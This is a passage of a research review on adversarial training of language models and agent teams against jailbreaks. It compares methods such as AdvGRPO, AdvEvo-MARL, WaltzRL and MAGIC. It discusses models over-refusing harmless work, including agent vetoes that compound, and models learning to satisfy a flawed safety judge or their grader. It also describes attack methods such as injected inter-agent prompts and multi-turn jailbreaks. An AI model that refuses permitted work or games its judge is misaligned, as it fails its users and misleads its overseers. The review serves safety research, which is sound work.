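Pairwise judging can also require more judgements than scoring each answer separately. With two answers per prompt, as in AdvGame, one comparison replaces two scores. With eight answers, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while scoring them takes eight.

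### Opposed rewards that don't favour gibberish

Directly opposed rewards can avoid the gibberish problem if the shared score measures what the attacker is supposed to achieve. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called AdvGRPO. A judge gives each reply to a harmful request a score $A$ from 0 to 1. To score well, the reply must be on-topic and either harmful or detailed. The attacker earns $A$ plus a separate reward for well-made prompts, and the defender earns $1 - A$.

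Gibberish now earns the attacker almost nothing but earns the defender nearly full marks, so the defender has an incentive to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one version of this by giving the defender zero if it switches to a non-Latin script when the request is in English. The score may also discourage safe alternative answers, because an on-topic reply with plenty of harmless detail can raise $A$, while a bare refusal keeps it near zero.

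Bullwinkel and colleagues' training with AdvGRPO was stable, whereas Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in their own game. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward separately, trains the attacker before the game starts, and updates the two models in turns of ten steps. Removing any one of these features made the defender less safe on average but did not make training unstable. Something else, perhaps the judge or the rewards themselves, must explain why GRPO was more stable for Bullwinkel and colleagues.

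Their results table takes AdvGame's figures from the AdvGame paper but measures the untrained Qwen2.5-7B afresh, and the two papers' baselines differ a lot. It is therefore better to compare each method with its own starting point:

| Method | WildJailbreak ASR | Lookalikes answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
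| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO has higher XSTest compliance than AdvGame. Most of that gap existed before training, since AdvGame lowered compliance by only 1.2 points. AdvGame cut successful WildJailbreak attacks by 88%, while AdvGRPO cut them by 63% with the smaller attacker and 75% with the larger one.

The larger attacker produced a safer defender that refused more lookalikes. AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests and leaves harmless ones in plain wording. A stronger attacker may therefore teach the defender to distrust disguised prompts, since none of the disguised prompts it trains on are harmless. Chance could also explain part of the difference. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated one configuration three times, the standard deviation of ASR on WildJailbreak was 5.4 points, or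 16.9 without the attacker's early training. Variation of that size could also account for the 8-point gap between AdvGame's fixed and learning attackers, but probably not for the 41-point effect of removing the averaged copy.

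## How should reward be divided among agents that share a task?

When several agents produce one result, each agent's reward should depend on both its own messages and the finished result, because scoring only one can reward the wrong behaviour. AdvEvo-MARL scores both when training teams of three agents against attackers. Its trained teams rarely produced harmful results, but the baseline in its published formula removes the part of the reward that the whole team shares. Its tests also don't measure over-refusal, which can build up quickly when any agent can stop the work.

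### Team rewards and individual rewards

Suppose a planner, a programmer and a checker build a program together. A team reward gives all three the same score for the finished program, while an individual reward scores each agent's own message. In the table, +1 means safe and −1 means unsafe, and the scores are listed in the order planner, programmer, checker.

| What happens | Team reward | Individual reward |
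|---|---|---|
| Every message and the program are safe | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| The planner passes on a harmful instruction, the programmer follows it, and the checker removes the harm | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 |
| Each message looks harmless, but the program is harmful | −1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, +1 |

In the second case, the team reward gives the planner full credit even though it made a mistake that the checker had to correct. In the third, the individual reward does not account for the combined outcome. For example, one agent might write code that reads saved passwords and another might write code that uploads files. Each piece of code has ordinary uses, but together they could steal the passwords.

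A team reward can still teach the planner to be careful, but only slowly. If the checker catches 90% of harmful instructions, a planner that passes them on receives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and one that drops them receives 1. The difference is 0.2, compared with 2 under the individual reward. If the checker catches 99%, the difference falls to 0.02, so a better checker gives the other agents less reason to be careful. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared final rewards hide individual contributions and can encourage free-riding.

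### How AdvEvo-MARL scores its agents

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, used three team layouts:

- In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it.
- In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises them into the final output.
- In a fully connected team, every agent can exchange messages with every other agent.

The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of how to turn a plain harmful request into a jailbreak. They then keep rewriting prompts while the defenders, who are the team's working agents, learn to solve maths problems and resist the attacks. The agents don't all share one set of weights, and they learn with REINFORCE++. Their rewards are

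$$R_{\text{defender}} = \alpha s + \beta t + \gamma f \qquad\qquad R_{\text{attacker}} = \gamma f - \alpha s$$

Here $s$ is +1 for safe output and −1 for unsafe output, and $t$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The format score $f$ is 0.5 if the output has the required structure and −0.1 otherwise. In the first half of training, the safety weight $\alpha$ is 1 and the task weight $\beta$ is 0.5. The two weights are then swapped. Without the format reward, a defender earns:

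| Output | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Safe but wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

An output can be correct but unsafe, for example if an agent solves the maths problem but also obeys a harmful instruction that an attacker has inserted into the problem. In the second half of training, such an output receives more reward than one that is safe but incorrect.

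A needless refusal counts as safe but wrong, since the task goes undone. To see when refusing pays, let $p$ be the probability that going ahead would be unsafe and $c$ the probability that the agent would then get the task right, and assume that the two are independent. Going ahead earns $\alpha(1-2p) + \beta(2c-1)$ on average, and refusing earns $\alpha - \beta$, so refusing earns more when

$$p > \frac{c\,\beta}{\alpha}$$

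For an easy task that the agent gets right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.45 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, so refusing is never the better choice in the second half. For a hard task that the agent gets right 20% of the time, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.4. The reward therefore makes refusal more attractive on hard problems, because an agent that will probably get the answer wrong gives up little by refusing. This happens even though difficulty has nothing to do with danger.

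The attackers' reward has no task term. Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, they gain nothing by provoking a needless refusal, so they have no incentive to look for harmless requests that the defenders mishandle.

Pan and colleagues explain that a defender's reward reflects both its own response and the team's final output, because the final output can be harmless even when some agents' responses are not. However, the formula has only one $s$ and one $t$, and it doesn't show how the assessments of the response and the final output are combined.

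### The baseline cancels what the team shares

AdvEvo-MARL subtracts the average reward of the agent's group, either the attackers or the defenders, in the same episode. For a group of $n$ agents, agent $k$'s advantage is

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Suppose each agent's reward is the sum of a team part $G$, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part $l_k$. The average then also contains $G$, and the subtraction removes it:

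$$A_k = (G + l_k) - (G + \bar{l}\,) = l_k - \bar{l}$$

The final outcome therefore has no effect on the update through $G$. If all the agents earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether they did well or badly. The table shows this for three defenders with the first-half weights.

| Episode | Rewards | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three safe and correct | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
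| All three unsafe and wrong | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First unsafe and wrong, others safe and correct | −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | −2, +1, +1 |
| First safe and correct, others unsafe and wrong | 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −0.5 | +2, −1, −1 |

In the second row the attack has completely succeeded, but the defenders learn nothing from it. Only the KL penalty still affects them, pulling them back towards their starting models. Normalising the advantages afterwards can't restore the lost information, because the first two rows are already identical.

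Pan and colleagues score the attackers on whether the final output achieves the malicious goal. This score is the same for every attacker in an episode, so it cancels out of their advantages, which then depend only on differences in formatting. An attacker alone in its group would always have an advantage of zero.

The baseline also makes teammates into rivals. With three agents, the formula is the same as

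$$A_k = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(r_k - \text{average reward of the other two})$$

so an agent can gain by making its teammates do worse. Suppose the first agent in a chain solves its part correctly and can explain it clearly or confusingly. If it is clear, all three earn 1.5 and its advantage is 0. If it is confusing and the other two give safe but wrong answers, they earn 0.5 each, the average is 0.83, and the first agent's advantage is +0.67. Training would then make the confusing message more likely. An ordinary baseline avoids this because it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but here the agent's action affects both its own reward and its teammates'.

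All of this follows from the published formula, but Pan and colleagues don't discuss it. They report the opposite, that the baseline made training steadier and improved cooperation. They also report that the attackers' prompts became more varied, which would be surprising if the attackers were learning only about formatting. Their code may calculate the baseline differently, perhaps by averaging over several episodes. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle this, and the abstract for *AdvEvo-MARL* at ICML 2026 describes the same group average.

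Comparing several attempts at the same task would fix the problem. If all three defenders earn 1.5 in one attempt and −1.5 in another, the average is 0, so each defender gets an advantage of +1.5 for the good attempt and −1.5 for the bad one.

### What AdvEvo-MARL achieved

Pan and colleagues tested the teams against three kinds of attack. NetSafe gives one agent a malicious personality, AutoInject inserts harmful prompts into the messages between agents, and UserHijack alters the user's instructions. The last two each use three sets of harmless tasks: AIME (a school mathematics competition), GPQA (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The next table averages the seven resulting test conditions with equal weight. Each cell gives ASR, then the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. All the agents are 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

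| Layout | Untrained team | With a guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5% / 23.1% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 2.1% / 4.6% |
| Tree | 28.4% / 25.8% | 6.3% / 12.7% | 2.8% / 7.4% |
| Fully connected | 30.8% / 50.3% | 8.6% / 33.0% | 6.3% / 27.0% |

The trained team had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) in every layout, without an extra agent to watch the messages. But adding one guard agent to the untrained team achieved 83% to 91% of the same reduction. Asking each agent to check its own input was much less reliable. In the fully connected team, it raised ASR from 28.3% to 38.3% when UserHijack altered AIME problems.

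Unsafe behaviour spread most in the fully connected team, where each agent's messages reach all the others. According to the paper's text, the share of unsafe agents stayed below 35% for the trained models in every setting, but the results table lists shares as high as 45.2% for the 7-billion-parameter team and 50.4% for the 3-billion-parameter team.

The chain's NetSafe result shows why agents shouldn't be judged by the final output alone. The trained team produced harmful output in 1.0% of cases, but 19.1% of its agents behaved unsafely at some point. With a guard agent, the figures were 2.0% and 2.7%. The trained team often kept harm out of the final output without stopping it earlier, so a reward based only on that output would give the unsafe agents full credit.

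After training, the larger models were more accurate than their untrained counterparts on all three kinds of task, by up to 3.67%, and the smaller models' accuracy fell by at most 3%. The success rate of NetSafe attacks was 12% lower when the defenders trained against attackers that also learned than when they trained against a fixed pool of attack prompts. Training the defenders as a team instead of separately also lowered the success rate by 12%.

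Without the group baseline, training became unstable and the defenders' answers became about 13.3% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution at the expense of finishing the task. The defenders may have been refusing too often, but answer length alone can't show that. If a normal answer has 400 tokens and a refusal has 20, the average would fall by 13.3% whether 14% of answers became refusals (0.14 × 380 / 400) or every answer lost about 53 tokens with no refusals at all.

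AdvEvo-MARL's task scores show that its agents can still do ordinary technical work, but its effect on borderline requests is unknown. The tasks are competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems, which rarely resemble harmful requests. An agent could get every AIME problem right and still refuse to discuss shoplifting with a shopkeeper.

### Evo-MARL's team reward

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a chain of three agents with a team reward alone. One agent analyses the problem, the next solves it and the last verifies the answer. All three earn +1 if the final response is safe and another +0.5 if it is correct, with penalties for unsafe or wrong responses. The program develops attacks by randomly changing and combining prompts and keeping the ones that work best, rather than by reinforcement learning. To imitate an infection, it inserts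 the attack into the responses of one agent and every agent after it.

Evo-MARL's three agents share weights and learn with GRPO. Because GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt, Evo-MARL doesn't have AdvEvo-MARL's cancellation problem. Like other methods that use team rewards, though, it can reinforce an agent's mistake. If the verifier removes a harmful instruction that the analyst passed on, training reinforces both agents' messages.

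| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, JailBreakV | 22.6% | 17.4% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| ASR, HarmBench with images | 69% | 48% | 76% | 68% |
| ASR, MultiJail in English | 17% | 13% | 43% | 36% |
| Accuracy, MATH | 43% | 48% | 57% | 60% |

The first two tests count only attacks that had already fooled another model placed in front of the team, which partly explains the high rates. Training reduced harmful answers in every test, though usually by less than a quarter. The MATH gains are three and five questions out of 100, so they could be due to chance. The other test of usefulness was creative writing, and Evo-MARL didn't measure over-refusal.

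### Measuring one agent's contribution

Little research has yet examined how to divide reward within teams of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, lists 56 core methods, only four of which are for multiple agents.

Li and colleagues use a form of difference reward, which compares the team's result with and without one agent. In the earlier example, where the checker removes harm that the planner let through, removing the checker would change the outcome from +1 to −1, so the checker gets a reward of 2. Removing the planner would leave the outcome at +1, so the planner gets 0. This is better than giving both agents full marks, but it doesn't penalise the planner's mistake, which an extra reward for each agent's own message would do.

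Removing one agent at a time also undervalues backups. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of harmful instructions independently. Together they miss 1%, while either one alone would miss 10%. Each checker's average credit on harmful instructions is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, compared with 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for a checker working alone. If checking takes effort or risks a needless refusal, either one might learn to leave it to the other.

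Li and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, with one agent that thinks and another that solves. It often improved accuracy, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Their second method lets the agents evaluate themselves and each other, but limits these evaluations so that the actual result counts most.

*LangMARL* (2026) has a central critic read the whole exchange after it ends and describe each agent's contribution in words, then uses these descriptions to improve the agents. Such a critic could report that the planner passed on a harmful instruction and that the checker caught one, which a single team score can't show. But the agents' improvement depends on whether the critic correctly identifies what each agent caused.

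### When any agent can refuse

Even a well-designed reward for each agent can produce a team that refuses too much. If each of $n$ agents wrongly refuses a share $p$ of harmless tasks, the errors are independent, and any refusal stops the work, the team refuses

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, three agents block 14.3% of harmless tasks and ten block 40.1%. For ten agents to block only 5% together, each could wrongly refuse at most about 0.5%.

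A different voting rule changes the balance. The next table assumes that each agent also fails to stop 20% of harmful tasks.

| Rule | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 5% | 20% |
| Any of three can refuse | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must refuse | 0.7% | 10.4% |

Majority voting makes both kinds of error less common than with one agent, but it allows 13 times as many harmful tasks as giving every agent a veto. It also requires all three agents to see enough of the task to judge it, and agents in a chain often can't.

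Real agents' errors aren't independent. Suppose 10% of harmless tasks look suspicious, and each agent refuses 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01), but the refusals now fall on many of the same tasks:

| Number of agents | Suspicious-looking tasks refused | Other tasks refused | All harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
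| 10 | 99.5% | 9.6% | 18.6% |

The totals are well below 14.3% and 40.1%, but a team of ten would refuse nearly every harmless task that looked suspicious. A test using ordinary tasks could easily miss this.

Correlation also makes extra agents less useful against harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that see the same input. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful prompts and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

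$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Two agents that each miss 20% would both miss 4% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, about the same as between two agents' refusals in the example above, they would both miss 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8%.

Correlations of this size are realistic, at least when models judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel provided about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between more accurate models and between models that shared characteristics. Agents built on the same model, as in Pan and colleagues' teams, would probably be more alike than Kohli's judges.

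Combining safeguards can also cause more refusals than their separate error rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model, including a guard classifier and a system prompt that encourages refusal. From measurements of each safeguard alone, they predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before the next one receives it. These were layers around a single model rather than agents with separate jobs, but agents also rewrite what they pass on.

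A veto does less damage if the agent can try again. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless team coding tasks, yet the agents retried and completed about as many tasks as before. If three agents each wrongly refuse 5% of tasks, the team loses 14.3% of its tasks. A second attempt cuts that loss to 3.0% if each agent repeats only a fifth of its wrong refusals.

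### Over-refusal in a simulated laboratory

The most direct measurement of over-refusal in an agent team comes from Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent a malicious instruction, meant to cause an explosion, that the agents could pass on to each other. In a separate test, they gave individual agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many of them the agents followed.

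The researchers compared two kinds of defence. Safety instructions in the system prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages. A "memory vaccine" instead gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. The active version of each defence also encouraged agents to stop the message from spreading. These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
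|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented about 11 explosions per hundred simulations but made the agents reject many more harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o followed 91.7% of the unusual instructions with no defence and 16.7% with active safety instructions. The active vaccine protected the laboratory at least as well on average, without measurably reducing cooperation. A concrete example of an attack may have helped the agents recognise one, whereas a general warning made them suspicious of anything unusual.

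The cooperation test measures one agent's response, so the effect on a whole task could be larger. If a task required three agents in turn to accept an unusual instruction, and their decisions were independent, all three would accept in 66% of tasks with no defence (0.871³), 14% with passive safety instructions (0.523³) and 67% with the active vaccine.

These defences are prompts and inserted memories, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would do. But AdvEvo-MARL could use the same kind of test and add its harmless instructions to the training. With the second-half weights, an agent would earn −0.5 for refusing one of these instructions and 1.5 for carrying it out correctly. The reward already favours accepting them, but the maths problems used in training give the agents little practice in recognising them.

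## Do the gains hold under other judges, stronger attacks and larger models?

Training an attacker and a defender together still reduces harmful answers when other judges do the scoring, but some of those judges detect much more remaining harm than the original judge did. Attacks that adapt to the model still succeed often, especially over several turns of conversation. WaltzRL has had fewer of these checks than its rivals. WildGuard supplied both WaltzRL's training labels and its test scores, and the tests used only fixed prompts. The published experiments on WaltzRL, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame all used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest chatbots.

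### When one judge sets both the reward and the score

A model that learns from a judge earns reward for any reply the judge approves, including harmful replies that the judge fails to recognise. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of jailbreaks and the judge detects 90% of those answers, so the measured ASR is 36%. Suppose training then lowers the true rate to 15%, but the judge misses two-thirds of the remaining harmful answers, so the measured ASR is 5%. The model has improved, but its true ASR is three times the measured one.

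*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning pushes models toward what their grader wants. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. If longer training generally has this effect, the judge's mistakes matter more as training goes on.

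WaltzRL rewards both agents based on WildGuard's labels. If WildGuard labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the feedback agent learns to approve such answers, and the test also counts them as safe.

Fitting the judge can't explain all of WaltzRL's improvement, though. The untrained pair of agents never learned from WildGuard's labels, yet it achieved 57% of the full system's reduction in average ASR and 72% of its reduction in average ORR. The comparison with single-model training is also fairly safe from this problem, since Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard's labels to train that model too.

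### Self-RedTeam's defence against the charge

Liu and colleagues also trained with WildGuard and used it in many of their tests. They give three reasons to think Self-RedTeam didn't simply learn to score well with WildGuard.

The most convincing evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge and keeping WildGuard for testing. ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% before training to 44.1%, lower than the 48.9% reached after training with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's particular mistakes, they should have shrunk. Eight of eleven measures improved and one stayed the same. The other two, both measures of benign compliance, fell from 97.9% to 97.6% on WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes and from 96.0% to 94.9% on XSTest. The gains could still come from exploiting mistakes that both judges make, and classifiers built for the same job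 probably share some.

Liu and colleagues also cite their tests with adaptive attacks, in which HarmBench's classifier or GPT-4o judged the replies. ASR fell in all nine comparisons, across three sizes of Qwen model and three attack methods. This is good evidence of a real reduction in harm, because neither judge was used in training. The tests don't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

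For XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, the test program sends each reply to a harmfulness or refusal classifier, according to the paper's appendix. Liu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks don't rely on a guard model because they come with their own labels, but the labels only mark whether the prompt is harmful. Self-RedTeam also didn't improve every model on all four benchmarks, contrary to what Liu and colleagues state. Llama's rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

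### GPT-4o finds more harm than a guard model

Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to train MAGIC and to judge most of their tests, but they also report some results with GPT-4o as the judge. Both judges assessed replies to the 320 plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench's test set, so the attack success rates under each can be compared.

| Model | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 25.0% | 25.6% |
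| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC | 0.6% | 6.3% |

For the smaller model, the judges agree almost exactly before training. After MAGIC's training, Qwen3Guard flags about 6 harmful answers and GPT-4o flags 43. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap even though it trained with WildGuard, so MAGIC may not have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard specifically. The two guard models may miss the same kinds of harm, and both kinds of training may exploit this. The test programs may also differ. The one using Qwen3Guard passed on only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so Qwen3Guard would have missed any harm that came later.

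GPT-4o scored replies from 0 to 5, and Wen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only at 5, so a low threshold for harm doesn't explain its higher counts. They argue that GPT-4o's finer scale makes it better at telling well-defended models apart.

Training helps under either judge. For the 14-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's reduction in ASR is larger under GPT-4o (11.6 points against 8.8). But the near-zero rates of harm don't hold up under GPT-4o. With the MAGIC-trained Llama, a guard model labelled none of the replies harmful, while GPT-4o put ASR at 16.9%, down from 26.7% before training.

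WaltzRL's ASR of 4.6% on WildJailbreak could also be lower than the true rate. Relabeling the existing replies with a second judge would test this without any new training.

### One system, three sets of results

Three teams have tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell below gives the result before training and then after it.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
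|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| ASR, DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| Lookalikes answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 99.2% → 98.0% | 100% → 98.4% |
| XSTest answered | 94.8% → 96.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |

The main safety result holds up well. The two later teams measured lower ASRs on WildJailbreak than Liu and colleagues did, both before and after training, but the relative reductions are similar, at 43%, 37% and 41%.

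On XSTest, compliance after training is 13.2 points lower in Paulus and colleagues' results than in the original ones, but 12.4 points of that gap already existed before training. The gap probably comes from scoring, since they changed both the judge and its instructions. Wen and colleagues' result for the untrained model is close to the original one, but their result for the trained model is 5.6 points lower, or 14 prompts out of 250. A judge that was stricter about everything would have lowered both results, so the drop probably has another cause. Qwen3Guard might be more likely to classify the trained model's replies as refusals because of their style, or the teams might have tested different versions of the model.

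The DAN results suggest that the version of the model or its setup matters. Liu and colleagues report a 43% reduction, while the other two teams found essentially none. The judge probably isn't the reason, because two quite different judges agree here. Both later teams used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that Liu and colleagues had released, whereas the original figures are averages over three training runs. Another possible reason is the prompt format, since Self-RedTeam's defender was trained with an instruction to reason before answering and could behave differently without it. The test questions are a less likely cause, because all three teams used the same public evaluation suite.

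Running all three judges on one saved set of replies would show how much the scores depend on the judge. Until someone does this, a five-point difference between systems tested in different papers is very weak evidence that one system is better.

### Could WaltzRL tell its prompts apart by style?

WaltzRL's training data could let the agents learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by style instead of content. All 10,000 harmful prompts were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and all 10,000 harmless ones came from OR-Bench. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, a jailbreak about cracking passwords runs to more than a hundred words and includes a television character, a fictional exercise and a reassurance that everything is legal, while the two harmless requests are single sentences of ten or eleven words.

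A conversation agent that refused every long, theatrical prompt and answered every short one could therefore earn almost the full reward without learning what makes a request harmful. The tests cover some of the cases where this rule would fail, but not all of them:

| Kind of prompt | Used in training | WaltzRL's test results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, worded as a jailbreak | 10,000 | ASR of 4.6% on WildJailbreak and 6.2% on FORTRESS |
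| Harmful, plainly worded | None | ASR of 0.3% on StrongREJECT |
| Harmless, on a sensitive topic | 10,000 | ORR of 9.9% on OR-Bench and 5.4% on FORTRESS |
| Harmless, worded like a jailbreak | None | None |

The StrongREJECT result is evidence against the crudest form of the shortcut, judging by style alone, because a model that did this would have answered those plain requests. But Llama gave no harmful answers on this test before training, and the KL penalty would have helped to preserve that behaviour. The result therefore shows that Llama still refused plain requests after WaltzRL training, but not that it learned to judge content.

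FORTRESS is better evidence, since neither its harmful nor its harmless prompts came from the training sources. WaltzRL kept both error rates low there. The harmless prompts share a topic with the harmful ones, so a model can't separate them by topic alone. But they may not share the harmful prompts' elaborate wording, which could still help the model tell them apart.

WaltzRL has no published results on WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes, the test on which other systems did worst. AdvGame's Llama refused 30% of these prompts, and MAGIC's defender refused half of them when it trained on plain prompts without the game. WaltzRL is trained differently, and its feedback agent might correct many such refusals, but the published results don't rule out a refusal rate of 30% or more on these prompts.

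WildJailbreak's training set already contains harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so it would be easy to add some to WaltzRL's training. Adding plainly worded harmful requests too would fill both gaps in the table, so a prompt's style would no longer predict the right response.

Labelling prompts by their source has a smaller side effect: some OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless are probably harmful despite the filtering. If the share were 1.8%, as in Cui and colleagues' worked example, about 180 of the 10,000 would be mislabelled. On those prompts, a refusal gets a reward of 0 because it counts as over-refusal, and a harmful answer gets 0 because WildGuard checks the reply separately. Only a safe alternative answer gets 1, so the mislabelling shouldn't teach the model to give harmful help.

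### Attacks that adapt to the model

Fixed test prompts were written without knowledge of the model being tested, but a determined attacker can adjust to its replies. Tests that allow this generally produce higher attack success rates. The highest come from X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation:

| Test | Harmful requests | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
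| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 50 | 88.0% | 62.0% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 88.0% | 80.0% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 50 | 76.0% | 66.0% | – |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 158 | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Self-RedTeam's improvement on the 7-billion-parameter model is four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. MAGIC's improvement is 15 requests out of 158. These models had no training against multi-turn attacks, so some weakness is expected, but an attacker willing to spend enough turns would still get harmful help on most of the requests.

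Wen and colleagues counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of ten attempts worked, so the percentages are higher than the success rate of a typical attempt. Individual attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against the untrained model, 50.4% against Self-RedTeam and 43.0% against MAGIC. If every attempt against MAGIC had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of ten would have worked on 99.6% of requests ($1 - 0.57^{10}$). The actual figure was 85.4%, because MAGIC resisted all ten attempts on about 23 requests. Its protection is therefore strong on some requests and weak on others.

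Counting the best of ten attempts is still reasonable, because a real attacker needs only one success. It is also demanding, since an overall success rate of 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per attempt if attempts are independent.

Single-turn attacks succeed less often against the trained models. The next table gives the attack success rates of three established methods on HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B.

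| Source and defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues: untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues: Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues: AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues: untrained | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% |
| Wen and colleagues: Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Wen and colleagues: MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

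Self-RedTeam scores about the same in both papers, so a rough comparison between AdvGame and MAGIC is reasonable. AdvGame was much safer against PAIR and TAP, while MAGIC was safer against GCG. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus and colleagues explain that they designed AdvGame to resist attacks in readable language, and GCG's prompts usually aren't readable.

Wen and colleagues gave several of the attack methods only three rounds to improve, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Even within that limit, a fourth method, AutoDAN-turbo, succeeded on 54.7% of requests against MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender, while MAGIC's own attacker succeeded on only 9.0% of a different set of requests. A defender's results against the attacker it trained with are therefore a poor predictor of its results against others.

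Low success rates for adaptive attacks can also hide over-refusal. PAIR, TAP and GCG succeeded against the GRPO version of AdvGame on Llama only 7.6% to 9.4% of the time, the lowest rates for any Llama model in the paper. But the same model answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble harmful ones. These adaptive tests are all designed to elicit harmful answers, and none is designed to find harmless prompts that the model refuses. The attackers in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame learned to write such prompts, so they could be used to test for over-refusal.

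Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested WaltzRL only on fixed English prompts. Those prompts predate the system, so nobody wrote them to mislead its feedback agent.

### What might change in larger models

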